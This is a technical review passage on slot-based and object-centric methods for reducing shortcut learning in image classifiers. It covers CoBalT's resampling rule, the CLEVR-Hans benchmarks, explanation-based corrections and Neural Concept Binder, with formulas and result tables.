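Rubinstein and colleagues conclude from their results that the goal of obtaining object-centric representations "has been largely achieved", because a segmenter can separate the objects and an ordinary encoder can then represent each one. They have a strong case if the goal is separation. Unlike slot attention, encoding cut-outs rules out leakage, and it works with any encoder and any number of objects. The vectors also share a format because the same encoder produces them all.

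The case for OCCAM is weaker in visual reasoning. OCCAM enlarges every cut-out to fill the frame, so the resulting vector no longer shows the object's original position or size. To decide whether a red cube is left of a blue sphere, a model would have to recover the positions from the masks. That step is easy to add, but Rubinstein and colleagues tested only classification, where a single object determines the answer. OCCAM also takes more computation than a slot model, which encodes the image once. When five models vote on the foreground, OCCAM needs 50 encoder passes for an image with ten regions.

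Removing the background can also lower accuracy. When Janouskova and colleagues gave SigLIP2 only the selected box, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 82.1% to 77.2%, partly because the box sometimes missed the object and partly because context helps. A model specialized in biology lost nearly five points on fungi, whose surroundings help identify the species. They recovered most such losses by also classifying the whole image and keeping whichever answer had the higher weighted confidence. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 82.4%, slightly better than using the whole image alone, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.7 points compared with using only the box.

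*Rethinking Object-Centric Representations in the Era of Foundational Segmentation Models*, a workshop abstract on OCCAM, makes the narrower and better-supported claim that slot-based methods do not generalize better than segmentation masks on data with misleading backgrounds. It calls for benchmarks that would show where slots are the better choice. Good masks already exist for everyday photographs, where the open problem is selecting the foreground, and slot attention does not solve that either.

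## Using slots to rebalance the training data

CoBalT (Concept Balancing Technique), a method from Arefin and colleagues, uses slots only to identify unusual training images, such as waterbirds in a forest, so it does not need to determine which region holds the object. It then trains an ordinary classifier on whole images, sampling the unusual ones more often. This greatly improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Because the finished classifier contains no slots, the result supports using slots to find misleading cues but does not show that slot vectors are a robust input for a classifier.

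### Sorting slots into concepts

The first stage sorts image regions into a small number of recurring kinds, which Arefin and colleagues call concepts. On Waterbirds, these include water, trees and parts of birds. This stage uses no class labels or information about backgrounds.

Two versions of a network, a student and a teacher, each receive a different random crop of the same image. Each has an encoder (a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet), a small network that reduces each patch vector to 32 numbers, and a slot module with four slots. Gradient descent trains only the student. The teacher is a slow moving average of the student, and its starting slots keep 99% of their old values at each update.

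The slot module comes from *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning with Semantic Grouping* (2022) and is simpler than the 2020 original. The slots still compete for patches, but for only one round. Their starting values are learned and shared across the whole dataset, so a given slot tends to attend to the same kind of content in every image. If that content is missing, the slot may win no patches, in which case it is left out of training for that image.

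In this stage, the student learns to match the teacher's slot assignment for each patch that both crops contain. A second objective makes each student slot similar to the matching teacher slot and different from the others. This stage does not involve reconstructing the image.

CoBalT adds a dictionary of $K$ learned vectors $C_1,\dots,C_K$, one for each concept. The teacher assigns each of its slots to the nearest entry. The student gives a probability for every entry, which for slot $j$, scaled to length one and written $\bar z_j$, is

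$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert C_i - \bar z_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\lVert C_k - \bar z_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Training pushes the student to give a high probability to the teacher's choice, and each dictionary entry drifts towards the teacher slots assigned to it. This is close to running k-means on the slots of the whole dataset.

The two networks could agree perfectly by putting every slot into the same concept. Arefin and colleagues discourage this by keeping the networks different. The networks see separate crops, the teacher changes slowly, and the teacher picks one concept for each slot while the student gives only probabilities. At the end of the stage, each image has a set of up to four concepts.

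### The sampling rule

The second stage fills each training batch one image at a time. The program picks a concept at random, then a class among the images that contain this concept, then a random image of that class. If $T_{c,y}$ is the set of images of class $y$ that contain concept $c$, the probability of picking class $y$ is

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{w_{c,y}^{\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} w_{c,y'}^{\lambda}}, \qquad w_{c,y} = \frac{1}{|T_{c,y}|}.$$

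The sampling factor $\lambda$ controls how strongly the rule favours the rarer class.

Suppose that Waterbirds had only two concepts and that these matched the two backgrounds exactly. The land concept would contain 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of picking a waterbird from it is

$$\frac{1/56}{1/56 + 1/3498} = \frac{3498}{3554} \approx 0.984.$$

The water concept would contain 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, and the same calculation gives landbirds a probability of 0.852. Each concept supplies half of the images, so the four groups make up these percentages of the training batches:

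| Group | Ordinary sampling | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0 | 25.0 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8 | 25.0 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0 | 25.0 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the rule reverses the class proportions within a concept. Only $\lambda = 0$ makes them equal. A classifier could label 91.8% of the images in the $\lambda = 1$ batches correctly by calling every bird on land a waterbird and every bird on water a landbird.

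The overshoot comes from applying the weights to whole classes. Arefin and colleagues adapted their formula from SPARE, a method without slots introduced in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023). SPARE applies the weight to each image, so 3,498 images with a weight of 1/3,498 each add up to 1, as do 56 images with a weight of 1/56 each, and a factor of 1 produces balance. CoBalT's stated aim is also to balance classes within each concept where possible, so the reversal may not be intended. Arefin and colleagues nevertheless set $\lambda$ to 2 on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where a standard measure of cluster separation was low, and to 1 on the other datasets.

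### Images with several concepts

Real images usually contain several concepts, which makes the sampling less extreme. An image can enter a batch through any of its concepts, so its total chance per draw is

$$P(i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \frac{p_{c,y_i}}{|T_{c,y_i}|},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the image's set of concepts and $y_i$ its class.

A third concept in the example, "bird", would appear in every image and so cover 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule would pick a waterbird from this concept 76.8% of the time, nearly always one on water. Averaged over the three concepts, the batches would be 34.1% waterbirds on land, 29.3% waterbirds on water, 28.8% landbirds on water and 7.9% landbirds on land. The last group would still be too small, but the background would predict the opposite class much less well than with two concepts. Overlapping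 concepts like these may be why CoBalT works on Waterbirds despite its high sampling factor.

The rule does not distinguish misleading concepts from useful ones. If the first stage mistakenly put five landbirds in a concept for gull-like bodies that also contained 500 waterbirds, the rule would select a landbird from that concept 99% of the time. A concept that occurs in only one class doesn't cause this problem, because there is no second class to oversample.

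### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

CelebA, the collection of face photographs, becomes a test of shortcuts when the task is to tell blond hair from other hair colours. The irrelevant property is gender. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list the training images in each group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
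| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The correlation is more one-sided than in Waterbirds. About 94% of the blond people are women, but the people with other hair colours are split almost evenly between women and men. The classes are also unbalanced, so a classifier that never predicted "blond" would be right on 85% of the training images.

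CoBalT's result on CelebA depends heavily on when training stops. Arefin and colleagues tried three stopping criteria, all measured on the validation set: average accuracy, accuracy on the worst inferred group (a combination of class and concept), and accuracy on the worst true group. Only the third needs labels for the irrelevant property.

They compare CoBalT with several methods that don't use slots. MaskTune hides the image regions that most influenced a first classifier and continues training. XRM trains two models on separate halves of the data and infers groups from their mistakes. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, uses the true group of every training image to reduce the error on the worst group. These are worst-group accuracies, in percent:

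| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| MaskTune | none | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| XRM | none | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| CoBalT, stopped by average accuracy | none | 90.6 | 81.1 |
| CoBalT, stopped by inferred groups | none | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| CoBalT, stopped by true groups | validation set | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | training and validation sets | 89.9 | 88.9 |

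CoBalT does about as well as group DRO without needing group labels. On Waterbirds it also beats the other label-free methods in the table, but XRM does slightly better on CelebA. Average accuracy drops by a small amount, from 97.3% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.3% on CelebA with inferred groups.

Stopping training based on average validation accuracy works well on Waterbirds but lowers performance on CelebA by eight points. This is probably because the Waterbirds validation set places half of each class on each background, so a classifier that relies on the background already scores poorly on average. Even the "label-free" Waterbirds result therefore benefits from someone having balanced the validation images. CelebA's validation set isn't balanced this way, so average accuracy can be high despite errors on blond men.

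This problem affects other methods more. JTT trains a model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images that the first model misclassified. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 81.5% when true validation groups determined the stopping point and 40.6% when average accuracy did. Delzer and Bender likewise found that a validation set with few minority images is unreliable for choosing models and settings. CoBalT's inferred groups are therefore useful in their own right.

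Worst-group accuracy also depends on the size of the dictionary. On CelebA, it was 74.4% with four concepts and between 86.7% and 88.3% with eight, 12 or 16. On Waterbirds, using too many slots divided the images into smaller parts and lowered worst-group accuracy.

### Two shortcuts at once, and new backgrounds

UrbanCars is a good test for concepts because it has two misleading cues, the background and a second object. Methods that find a single group of unusual images often make a model rely less on one cue but more on the other. With slots, a countryside background and a cow can each have their own concept, and the same image can count towards both.

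CoBalT's worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 76.9% for SPARE and 28.4% for ordinary training. The lead over SPARE is uncertain because results varied between runs by 2.8 points for CoBalT and 1.8 for SPARE. A version of CoBalT with a different stopping criterion reached 76.8% and varied by 6.5 points. A comparison table by Rubinstein and colleagues also lists 90.8% for LLE, a method from the paper that introduced UrbanCars.

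BAR is a set of photographs of six kinds of action, each of which usually happens in a particular kind of place. CoBalT raised accuracy on BAR from 51.9% to 67.0%, while the best of the three competing methods reached 63.0%.

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-9. Arefin and colleagues trained on the original photographs and tested on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.3% on these images, and from 88.5% to 90.1% on objects with no background. They describe CoBalT as better than other methods on all the test sets, but in their table an earlier method, CIM, scores 81.1% on the random backgrounds. Resampling can only repeat existing images. The rare training images in Waterbirds show exactly the combinations that the test emphasizes, whereas ImageNet-9's test images combine objects with backgrounds that may never have appeared together in training.

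### How much the slots contribute

The final classifier for these photographs is an ordinary ResNet-50 that receives the whole picture and averages its features into one vector. It can still use the background, but resampling makes the background less predictive of the label. The results therefore don't test whether a bird's slot excludes information about the lake behind it. CoBalT could work even if slots contained a good deal of such leakage, as long as its dictionary still assigned most lakes to one concept and most forests to another.

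It is also unclear whether slots are necessary for finding the unusual images. Arefin and colleagues varied the number of slots and concepts, but they did not apply the same sampling rule to clusters of whole-image features. An older method, GEORGE, clusters whole-image features and reached only 76.2% on Waterbirds, but it also trains its final classifier differently.

SPARE is a stronger comparison. Early in training, the more strongly a misleading cue correlates with a class, the more it influences a network's output, so images without the usual cue produce different outputs from the rest of their class. SPARE clusters the outputs within each class after an epoch or two and then balances the clusters. Arefin and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 89.8%, below CoBalT's 90.6%, but Yang and colleagues, who developed SPARE, report 91.6%. However, SPARE used group labels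 from the validation set to decide when to cluster, and CoBalT does not need those labels.

Slots let people inspect the concepts, because a slot's mask shows which part of each image put that image in a cluster. A cluster of outputs shows only which images a network treats alike. If the masks for one concept all cover bamboo, a researcher can recognize the likely shortcut and decide whether it matters for the task.

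The two ways of using slots against background shortcuts each did better on one benchmark. On Waterbirds, Rubinstein and colleagues' OCCAM reached 83.3% with a ResNet-50 and slot masks, even though it used the true label to choose the mask. CoBalT scored seven points higher there, but OCCAM was far ahead on UrbanCars, with 98.4%. The encoders were pretrained differently, and only CoBalT was trained on the benchmarks.

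### Later methods

Slots are one of several workable sources of groups, and recent work has mostly looked for unusual images without them. Garg and colleagues train a classifier for one epoch on Waterbirds, send the images it gets wrong to separate branches, and train those branches further. The branches for difficult images received 82.2% of the landbirds on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, both slightly below CoBalT with inferred groups. Their comparison also includes *ExMap*, which clusters heat maps of the pixels that influence a classifier's decisions, with 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

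The groups used for rebalancing don't have to be exact. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images by how sensitive a trained model is to changes in them. It flagged about twice as many images as the minority groups contained, yet retraining with these groups still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. Sampling some ordinary images too often does little harm compared with missing rare ones. This helps explain how CoBalT can succeed with concepts that only loosely match the true groups.

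Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) point out in *SAGE* that all such resampling repeats the same few images, which reduces variety and encourages overfitting. In the example with three concepts, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 29 times for every 4,795 images drawn. Luo and colleagues also cluster the images first, but then train an image generator to produce new examples for the sparse clusters.

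*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, a method that combines groupings from several feature spaces, because a cue that is hard to detect in one may be obvious in another. CHORD improved worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, speech and text. Slots could in principle supply one of the groupings.

Gains measured on a ResNet-50 may not carry over to stronger encoders. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested debiasing methods on UrbanCars, using frozen CLIP features. Most had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same features.

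### Concepts need their own regions

According to Arefin and colleagues, a main limitation of CoBalT is that it assumes different concepts occupy different regions of the image. They suspect this is why its advantage is smaller on CelebA and coloured digits than on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and BAR. In CelebA, hair has its own region, but signs of gender are spread over the face and can include the hair. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also depends on location. It replaces the averaging step at the end of a convolutional network with learned attention, because relevant and misleading features are easier to separate before they are averaged across locations.

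Resampling can still help when a slot combines several concepts. On the coloured digits, CoBalT raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 74.5%, though SPARE reached 83.0%. A concept such as "red digit" is enough to identify which digits are rarely red, even if no slot separates colour from shape. When one region holds several concepts, Arefin and colleagues suggest dividing each slot into separate properties, as *LinSlot* also aims to do.

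## Shortcuts inside the object, such as its colour

Choosing the right slot does not help when the misleading cue is a property of the object itself, as with the coloured digits. Stammer and colleagues built the CLEVR-Hans dataset to test this kind of shortcut. Their slot-based model did better than an ordinary convolutional network, but its accuracy still fell by 17 points when the misleading colours and materials changed. Later models that divide each slot into properties have reduced this drop in some tests, but none has eliminated it without further information, such as a human correction or a few images in which the cue no longer predicts the label.

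### Large cubes that are always grey

CLEVR-Hans consists of scenes like those in CLEVR. The class of a scene depends on a combination of objects, and other objects may be present too. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

| Class | Rule | Extra regularity in training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey | The large cube has a random colour |
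| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images share the regularities of the training images, so a model that does well on validation but badly on the test has probably relied on those regularities.

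The confounding is total, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds, so the rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits the training labels as well as the true rule does. Grey alone is not enough to identify the class, because a large grey cube can also appear in an image of another class if that image has no large cylinder.

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four whose rules involve counting or position. In one of them, a small cyan object stands in front of two red objects, and in training the cyan object is always a cube. Four of the seven classes are confounded. Scores are comparable only if they cover the same classes. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), for example, tests a slot-based method on a version without the cyan class, because that class depends on the objects' relative positions.

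### Turning slots into named attributes

The model of Stammer and colleagues starts with slot attention trained on labelled objects, with ten slots. It predicts each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. For shape, size and colour, the model keeps only the most probable value, so a cube has a one under "cube" and zeros under "sphere" and "cylinder". These predictions form a table with one row per object.

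The reader is a set transformer, an attention network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. It predicts the class from the table and never receives the slot vectors.

To explain an answer, the researchers estimate how much each entry in the table contributed to it. They use integrated gradients, a method that raises all entries together from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the class score reacts to each one along the way. If $z$ is the table, $z_j$ one of its entries and $g$ the score for the class, the contribution of that entry is

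$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha.$$

The explanations omit negative contributions. An entry of zero also gets no credit, because the formula multiplies by $z_j$. An explanation can therefore show that "grey" counted in favour of class 1, but not that the absence of "red" did.

These contributions separate an object's colour from its shape, which the heat map of the coloured zero does not do. The slot's attention shares still show where the object is.

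### Results on CLEVR-Hans

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. "Corrected" means the researchers also trained the model to give the right explanations, using corrections from a simulated user.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
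| Convolutional network, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Slot-based model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Slot-based model, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The convolutional network had trouble mainly with the grey cube and very little with the metal sphere. If it classified every image of the other two classes correctly, its average accuracy of 70.3% means it recognized only 11% of class 1. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one in eight test cubes (12.5%) should be grey by chance. The network therefore seems to have recognized class 1 almost only when the cube was grey.

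The uncorrected slot-based model correctly classified 53.0% of the images in class 1, where colour was the misleading cue. This is a clear improvement, but the model still failed on nearly half of these images, and its accuracy on them varied by 9.6 points between runs.

All models lost less accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7, even on the classes that the two versions share. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this is because, with more classes, more training images contain a large grey cube without belonging to class 1, which makes grey a less useful cue.

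### How much of the gain comes from slots

On CLEVR-Hans3, the slot-based model beat the convolutional network by 11.4 points without any corrections, but the two models differ in much more than their use of slots. Stammer and colleagues had pretrained the slot module on the original CLEVR scenes, which lack CLEVR-Hans's link between large cubes and grey, using labels for every attribute of every object. The slot-based model therefore started with shape and colour as separate, named inputs, while the convolutional network had to learn everything from the class labels of the confounded images.

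A model trained with attribute labels could produce the same kind of table without slots. Stammer and colleagues mention that Mask R-CNN, a standard object detector, could replace the slot module. To isolate the effect of slots, an experiment would have to give the convolutional network the same pretraining or train the slot module without attribute labels.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) also objects that models tested on CLEVR-Hans usually receive complete attribute labels, which hides whether they would learn the right attributes without them. A model can sometimes give correct answers from wrong attributes, which the paper calls a reasoning shortcut. In one of the paper's tasks, an image is positive if two objects have the same colour and shape. In this task, a model can assign the first object's attributes to the second without affecting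 its answers.

Stammer and colleagues also tried giving the reader the true attributes instead of predicted ones. The corrected model then reached near-perfect test accuracy, so most of its remaining errors had come from wrong attribute predictions. They do not report this accuracy for the uncorrected model. It would have shown directly how much of the shortcut remains when every object description is perfect.

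Much of the reliance on shortcuts would probably remain even if the slots captured every object's properties perfectly, because the true rule and the shortcut fit the training labels equally well. Kapl and colleagues found that even a model given the true properties did much worse on new combinations when its training data became less varied.

### Correcting the explanation

A correction adds a second goal to training, which is that the explanation should match what a person considers relevant. In the main experiment, the simulated user marks the entries that should matter. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if entry $j$ of image $i$ should count and 0 otherwise. Training then adds the penalty

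$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j (A_{ij} - e_{ij})^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction.

The simulated user supplied the true class rule for every training image, so the 91.3% on CLEVR-Hans3 shows that the model can learn from complete instructions, but not that it can learn from much less guidance. The corrections also brought the explanations closer to the true rules, reducing their error by 73% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 54% on CLEVR-Hans7. For the two CLEVR-Hans7 classes that require counting, the reduction was only 29%. Stammer and colleagues suspect this is because the set transformer is poor at counting.

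Correcting heat maps helped much less on CLEVR-Hans3. The simulated user gave the convolutional network exact masks of the relevant objects, but test accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The masks direct the network to the cube, but the misleading colour is on the cube too.

A more realistic correction is a single rule that applies to all images, such as "never use grey". Here $A_{ij}$ marks the forbidden entries, and the penalty applies to the model's sensitivity to them:

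$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j \Big( A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial z_{ij}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{ik} \Big)^2$$

The term $\hat{y}_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for image $i$. If a small change in "grey" would change these probabilities, the penalty is usually large.

A simplified reader shows why this can work. Suppose it adds a weight $w_c$ for a cube and a weight $w_g$ for grey, and answers "class 1" if the total exceeds 3. Since every cube of class 1 is grey in training, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, say 4. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally, to 2 each. A red cube in the test set then scores only 2, so the reader misclassifies it. A penalty on $w_g$ moves the weights towards $w_c = 4$ and $w_g = 0$, which raises the red cube's score towards 4 and leaves the predictions on the training images unchanged.

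The rule against grey raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to 83%. Results varied considerably between runs, but on average the rule mostly moved errors from class 1 to the other classes. This may be because a model that no longer checks for grey assigns too many images to class 1.

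To give this correction, a person has to know that colour is irrelevant to class 1, which can't be learned from the training images. The person also has to notice that the model uses grey, and the model needs a separate input for grey that a penalty can target. Forbidding all colours would make class 3 impossible to learn, because its rule depends on blue and yellow. Grey was safe to forbid because no class rule depends on it.

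### When the rules are supplied

A model given the class rules from the start cannot learn a wrong one. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) combined slot attention with rules they wrote as logic programs. They pretrained the slot module on CLEVR with attribute labels, as in the earlier model.

The model converts each slot into facts with probabilities, such as "object 2 is a cube: 0.95". To check a rule, it multiplies the probabilities of the required facts. For class 1, suppose that object 2 is a cube with probability 0.95 and large with probability 0.98, and that object 5 is a cylinder with probability 0.90 and large with probability 0.99. Together these give

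$$0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 0.83.$$

The model makes this calculation for every way of assigning objects to the rule. It then combines the results $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with a smooth version of "or",

$$\tau \log \sum_m e^{x_m/\tau},$$

which is close to the largest $x_m$ when $\tau$ is small. If the result exceeds 1, the model rescales it. Colour does not occur in the rule for class 1, so a red cube gives the same answer as a grey one.

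This model scored 98.2% on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.4% on the test images, so the change in colours and materials did not lower its accuracy. On CLEVR-Hans7 it scored 93.6% on the validation images and 92.2% on the test images, where the corrected model of Stammer and colleagues scored 95.0%. Some rules in CLEVR-Hans7 depend on position, and Shindo and colleagues had to train separate detectors for relations such as "in front of", which can also make mistakes.

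The results on CLEVR-Hans3 also give indirect evidence about the figure that Stammer and colleagues did not report. With the right rules, attributes predicted by a similarly trained slot module were good enough for 98.4% accuracy. The uncorrected model's accuracy therefore probably fell to 81.7% mostly because of the rule its reader had learned, rather than because objects were badly described.

Shindo and colleagues describe their model as robust to confounded data if the classification rules are available. Such rules are easy to write for cubes and cylinders, but few people could write a reliable rule for telling a gull from a crow, and a model would then need to recognize every attribute in the rule.

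### Dividing a slot into properties

Attribute labels are expensive, so several researchers have tried to separate the properties inside a slot without them. An earlier model, SysBinder, divides each slot into blocks, each meant to hold one property. Every block has its own update networks and its own codebook, a small set of learned vectors. If $s_j^b$ is block $b$ of slot $j$, $D_B$ its length and $M^b$ the matrix whose rows are the codebook vectors, the model replaces the block with a weighted mix of those vectors:

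$$s_j^b \leftarrow \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_j^b\,(M^b)^\top}{\sqrt{D_B}}\right) M^b$$

This limits what a block can hold and encourages it to specialize. SysBinder learns by reconstructing images.

*Neural Concept Binder* (NCB, 2024) adds a step that clusters each block's vectors over many images, then replaces each block with the index of the nearest cluster. On CLEVR, this turns a slot of 2,048 numbers into 16 cluster indices, one per block. A person can look at example objects from a cluster and name it, for example "grey" or "sphere". These named clusters are the method's concepts.

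The cluster labels preserve most of the information about an object's properties. A simple classifier trained on 2,000 labelled objects predicted these properties with 97.3% accuracy from the cluster labels and 98.9% from the original blocks. With only 20 labelled objects, it was more accurate using the cluster labels (88.6%) than the original blocks (79.1%).

A set transformer trained on NCB's concepts still used the colour shortcut in a simpler version of CLEVR-Hans3, where each class depends on one object and the large cubes of class 1 are grey in training. Its accuracy was 99.2% on validation images and 79.3% on test images. In one respect, this experiment tests slots better than the original one, since neither the slots nor the concepts were learned from attribute labels. The result suggests that separating colour from shape inside the slot does not by itself make a classifier use shape.

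The separation does make the shortcut easier to find and correct. The researchers tried two corrections on one trained model: penalizing the classifier for relying on the grey concepts, and setting those concepts to zero before retraining the classifier. Both reduced the shortcut's effect considerably, but setting the concepts to zero worked better. It is also simpler, because training no longer has to balance two goals.

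Finding the right concepts to delete takes some care, because one colour can be spread across several of them. In an unconfounded version of the task, where the true rule for one class was "a large grey cube", the classifier used five important concepts for that class. Four involved grey, each in a different block, and one of these also included red. The fifth meant "large". Deleting only one grey concept would have left three others in place, and deleting the mixed one would also have removed some information about red. The classifier did not use the cube's shape, so the researchers summarized its rule as "a large gray object".

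*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes further obstacles to such corrections. One is concept leakage, in which a value meant to represent one concept also carries other information. If "large" carries some information about colour, setting "grey" to zero will not remove the colour completely. Some models even predict a concept when the part of the image that should show it is masked. The survey covers mainly models without slots, but a slot divided into blocks could have the same problems. NCB's cluster labels leave less room for hidden information than continuous vectors do, though the cluster for both red and grey shows that they don't rule it out.

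Bad corrections can make a model's concepts less useful. Neural Concept Binder (NCB) tested this with visual Sudoku puzzles, where pictures of objects stand for the digits. With ten example pictures per digit, a solver using NCB's original concepts completed 38.2% of the harder puzzles. It completed 49.0% after a simulated human removed unhelpful concepts, but only 27.8% after GPT-4 revised the original concepts, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed or merged too many concepts. Current models would probably do better, but the person or model giving corrections still has to understand what each concept means.

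### A few images that break the link

Another way to supply the missing information is to add some training images without the misleading regularity. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, tested how many of these a model needs. Their method uses NCB's concepts and trains three networks against one another. Merlin picks 12 concepts that should help a classifier called Arthur, while Morgana picks 12 that should mislead it. Arthur sees only the selected concepts and may refuse to answer. Its training objective is

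$$L_{\text{Arthur}} = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}},$$

where the two terms measure its errors on Merlin's and Morgana's selections, and refusing to answer Morgana does not count as an error. After training, only Merlin and Arthur remain in use.

The researchers compared this method with a linear and a nonlinear classifier that receive all of NCB's concepts. The table gives accuracy on unconfounded test images, in percent, for different shares of clean images in the training and validation data:

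| Dataset | Classifier | 0% clean | 1% clean | 5% clean | 20% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Linear | 90.5 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Nonlinear | 95.0 | 94.8 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | Merlin and Arthur | 94.2 | 97.1 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Linear | 85.3 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Nonlinear | 90.7 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | Merlin and Arthur | 92.2 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 97.7 |

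Without clean images, the method did not remove the shortcut. Its accuracy was lower on the test images than on the validation images, by 5.2 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 6.2 points on CLEVR-Hans7. Turan and colleagues write that it had the highest test accuracy of the three in this setting, but the nonlinear classifier scored 0.8 points higher on CLEVR-Hans3, a difference within the variation between runs.

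The contest between the networks can't help much here, because Morgana can only exploit weaknesses that show up in the training images. A rule that requires the cube to be grey makes no errors on those images, and if Morgana hides the grey, Arthur can refuse to answer without penalty. The rule first fails on a clean image with a red cube.

A few such images were enough to narrow the gap between validation and test accuracy. With 1% clean images, the gap fell to 2.3 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 3.5 on CLEVR-Hans7. With 5%, it was 0.7 and 2.2. The nonlinear classifier came much closer to the method at 20%, so the method's main advantage seems to be that it makes better use of a small number of clean images. Anyone who can collect about a hundred counterexamples may find this easier than inspecting concepts one by one.

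Even without clean images, these accuracies are much higher than those from 2021. The nonlinear classifier reached 95.0% on CLEVR-Hans3 with concepts learned without labels, while the uncorrected model of Stammer and colleagues reached 81.7% with labelled attributes. The cause of the improvement is hard to determine because the two studies used different object descriptions and training settings. NCB may have helped by describing each property several times, in different blocks, which could give the classifier more ways to detect shape.

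It is also unclear how much the slots contribute, because Turan and colleagues tested on the confounded data only classifiers that use NCB's concepts. When they removed the misleading regularities, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 97.9% on CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.7% on CLEVR-Hans7, while the Merlin and Arthur method scored 98.9% and 97.9%. Slots therefore gave no general advantage in accuracy on these scenes. Finding out whether they improve accuracy under confounding would require the same comparison on the confounded versions, with equal pretraining.

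### Concepts for objects in photographs

All of these experiments used rendered solids with a few properties. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) applies the idea to photographs, with object detectors instead of slots. Mask R-CNN or the Segment Anything Model proposes boxes around objects. The program crops each box and uses CLIP to describe the crop and the whole image with words from a fixed vocabulary. It then combines these descriptions and passes them to a linear classifier, whose weights a person can read.

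The researchers built COCOLogic, a benchmark that classifies photographs by logical rules about the objects in them. For example, the photographs in one class contain either a dog or a car but not both. Adding object descriptions raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8% with boxes from Mask R-CNN and to 62.4% with boxes from the Segment Anything Model. Turan and colleagues started from the same linear baseline of 58.8% and reached 70.1% with a nonlinear classifier that used only descriptions of the whole image, so such a gain doesn't require object descriptions.

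None of these tests used confounded training data, so they do not show whether object descriptions make a classifier less likely to use a shortcut. The paper does not claim this benefit. It acknowledges that concept-based models can learn shortcuts and that its method does not solve this problem, but argues that descriptions of single objects let people check and control a model in more detail.

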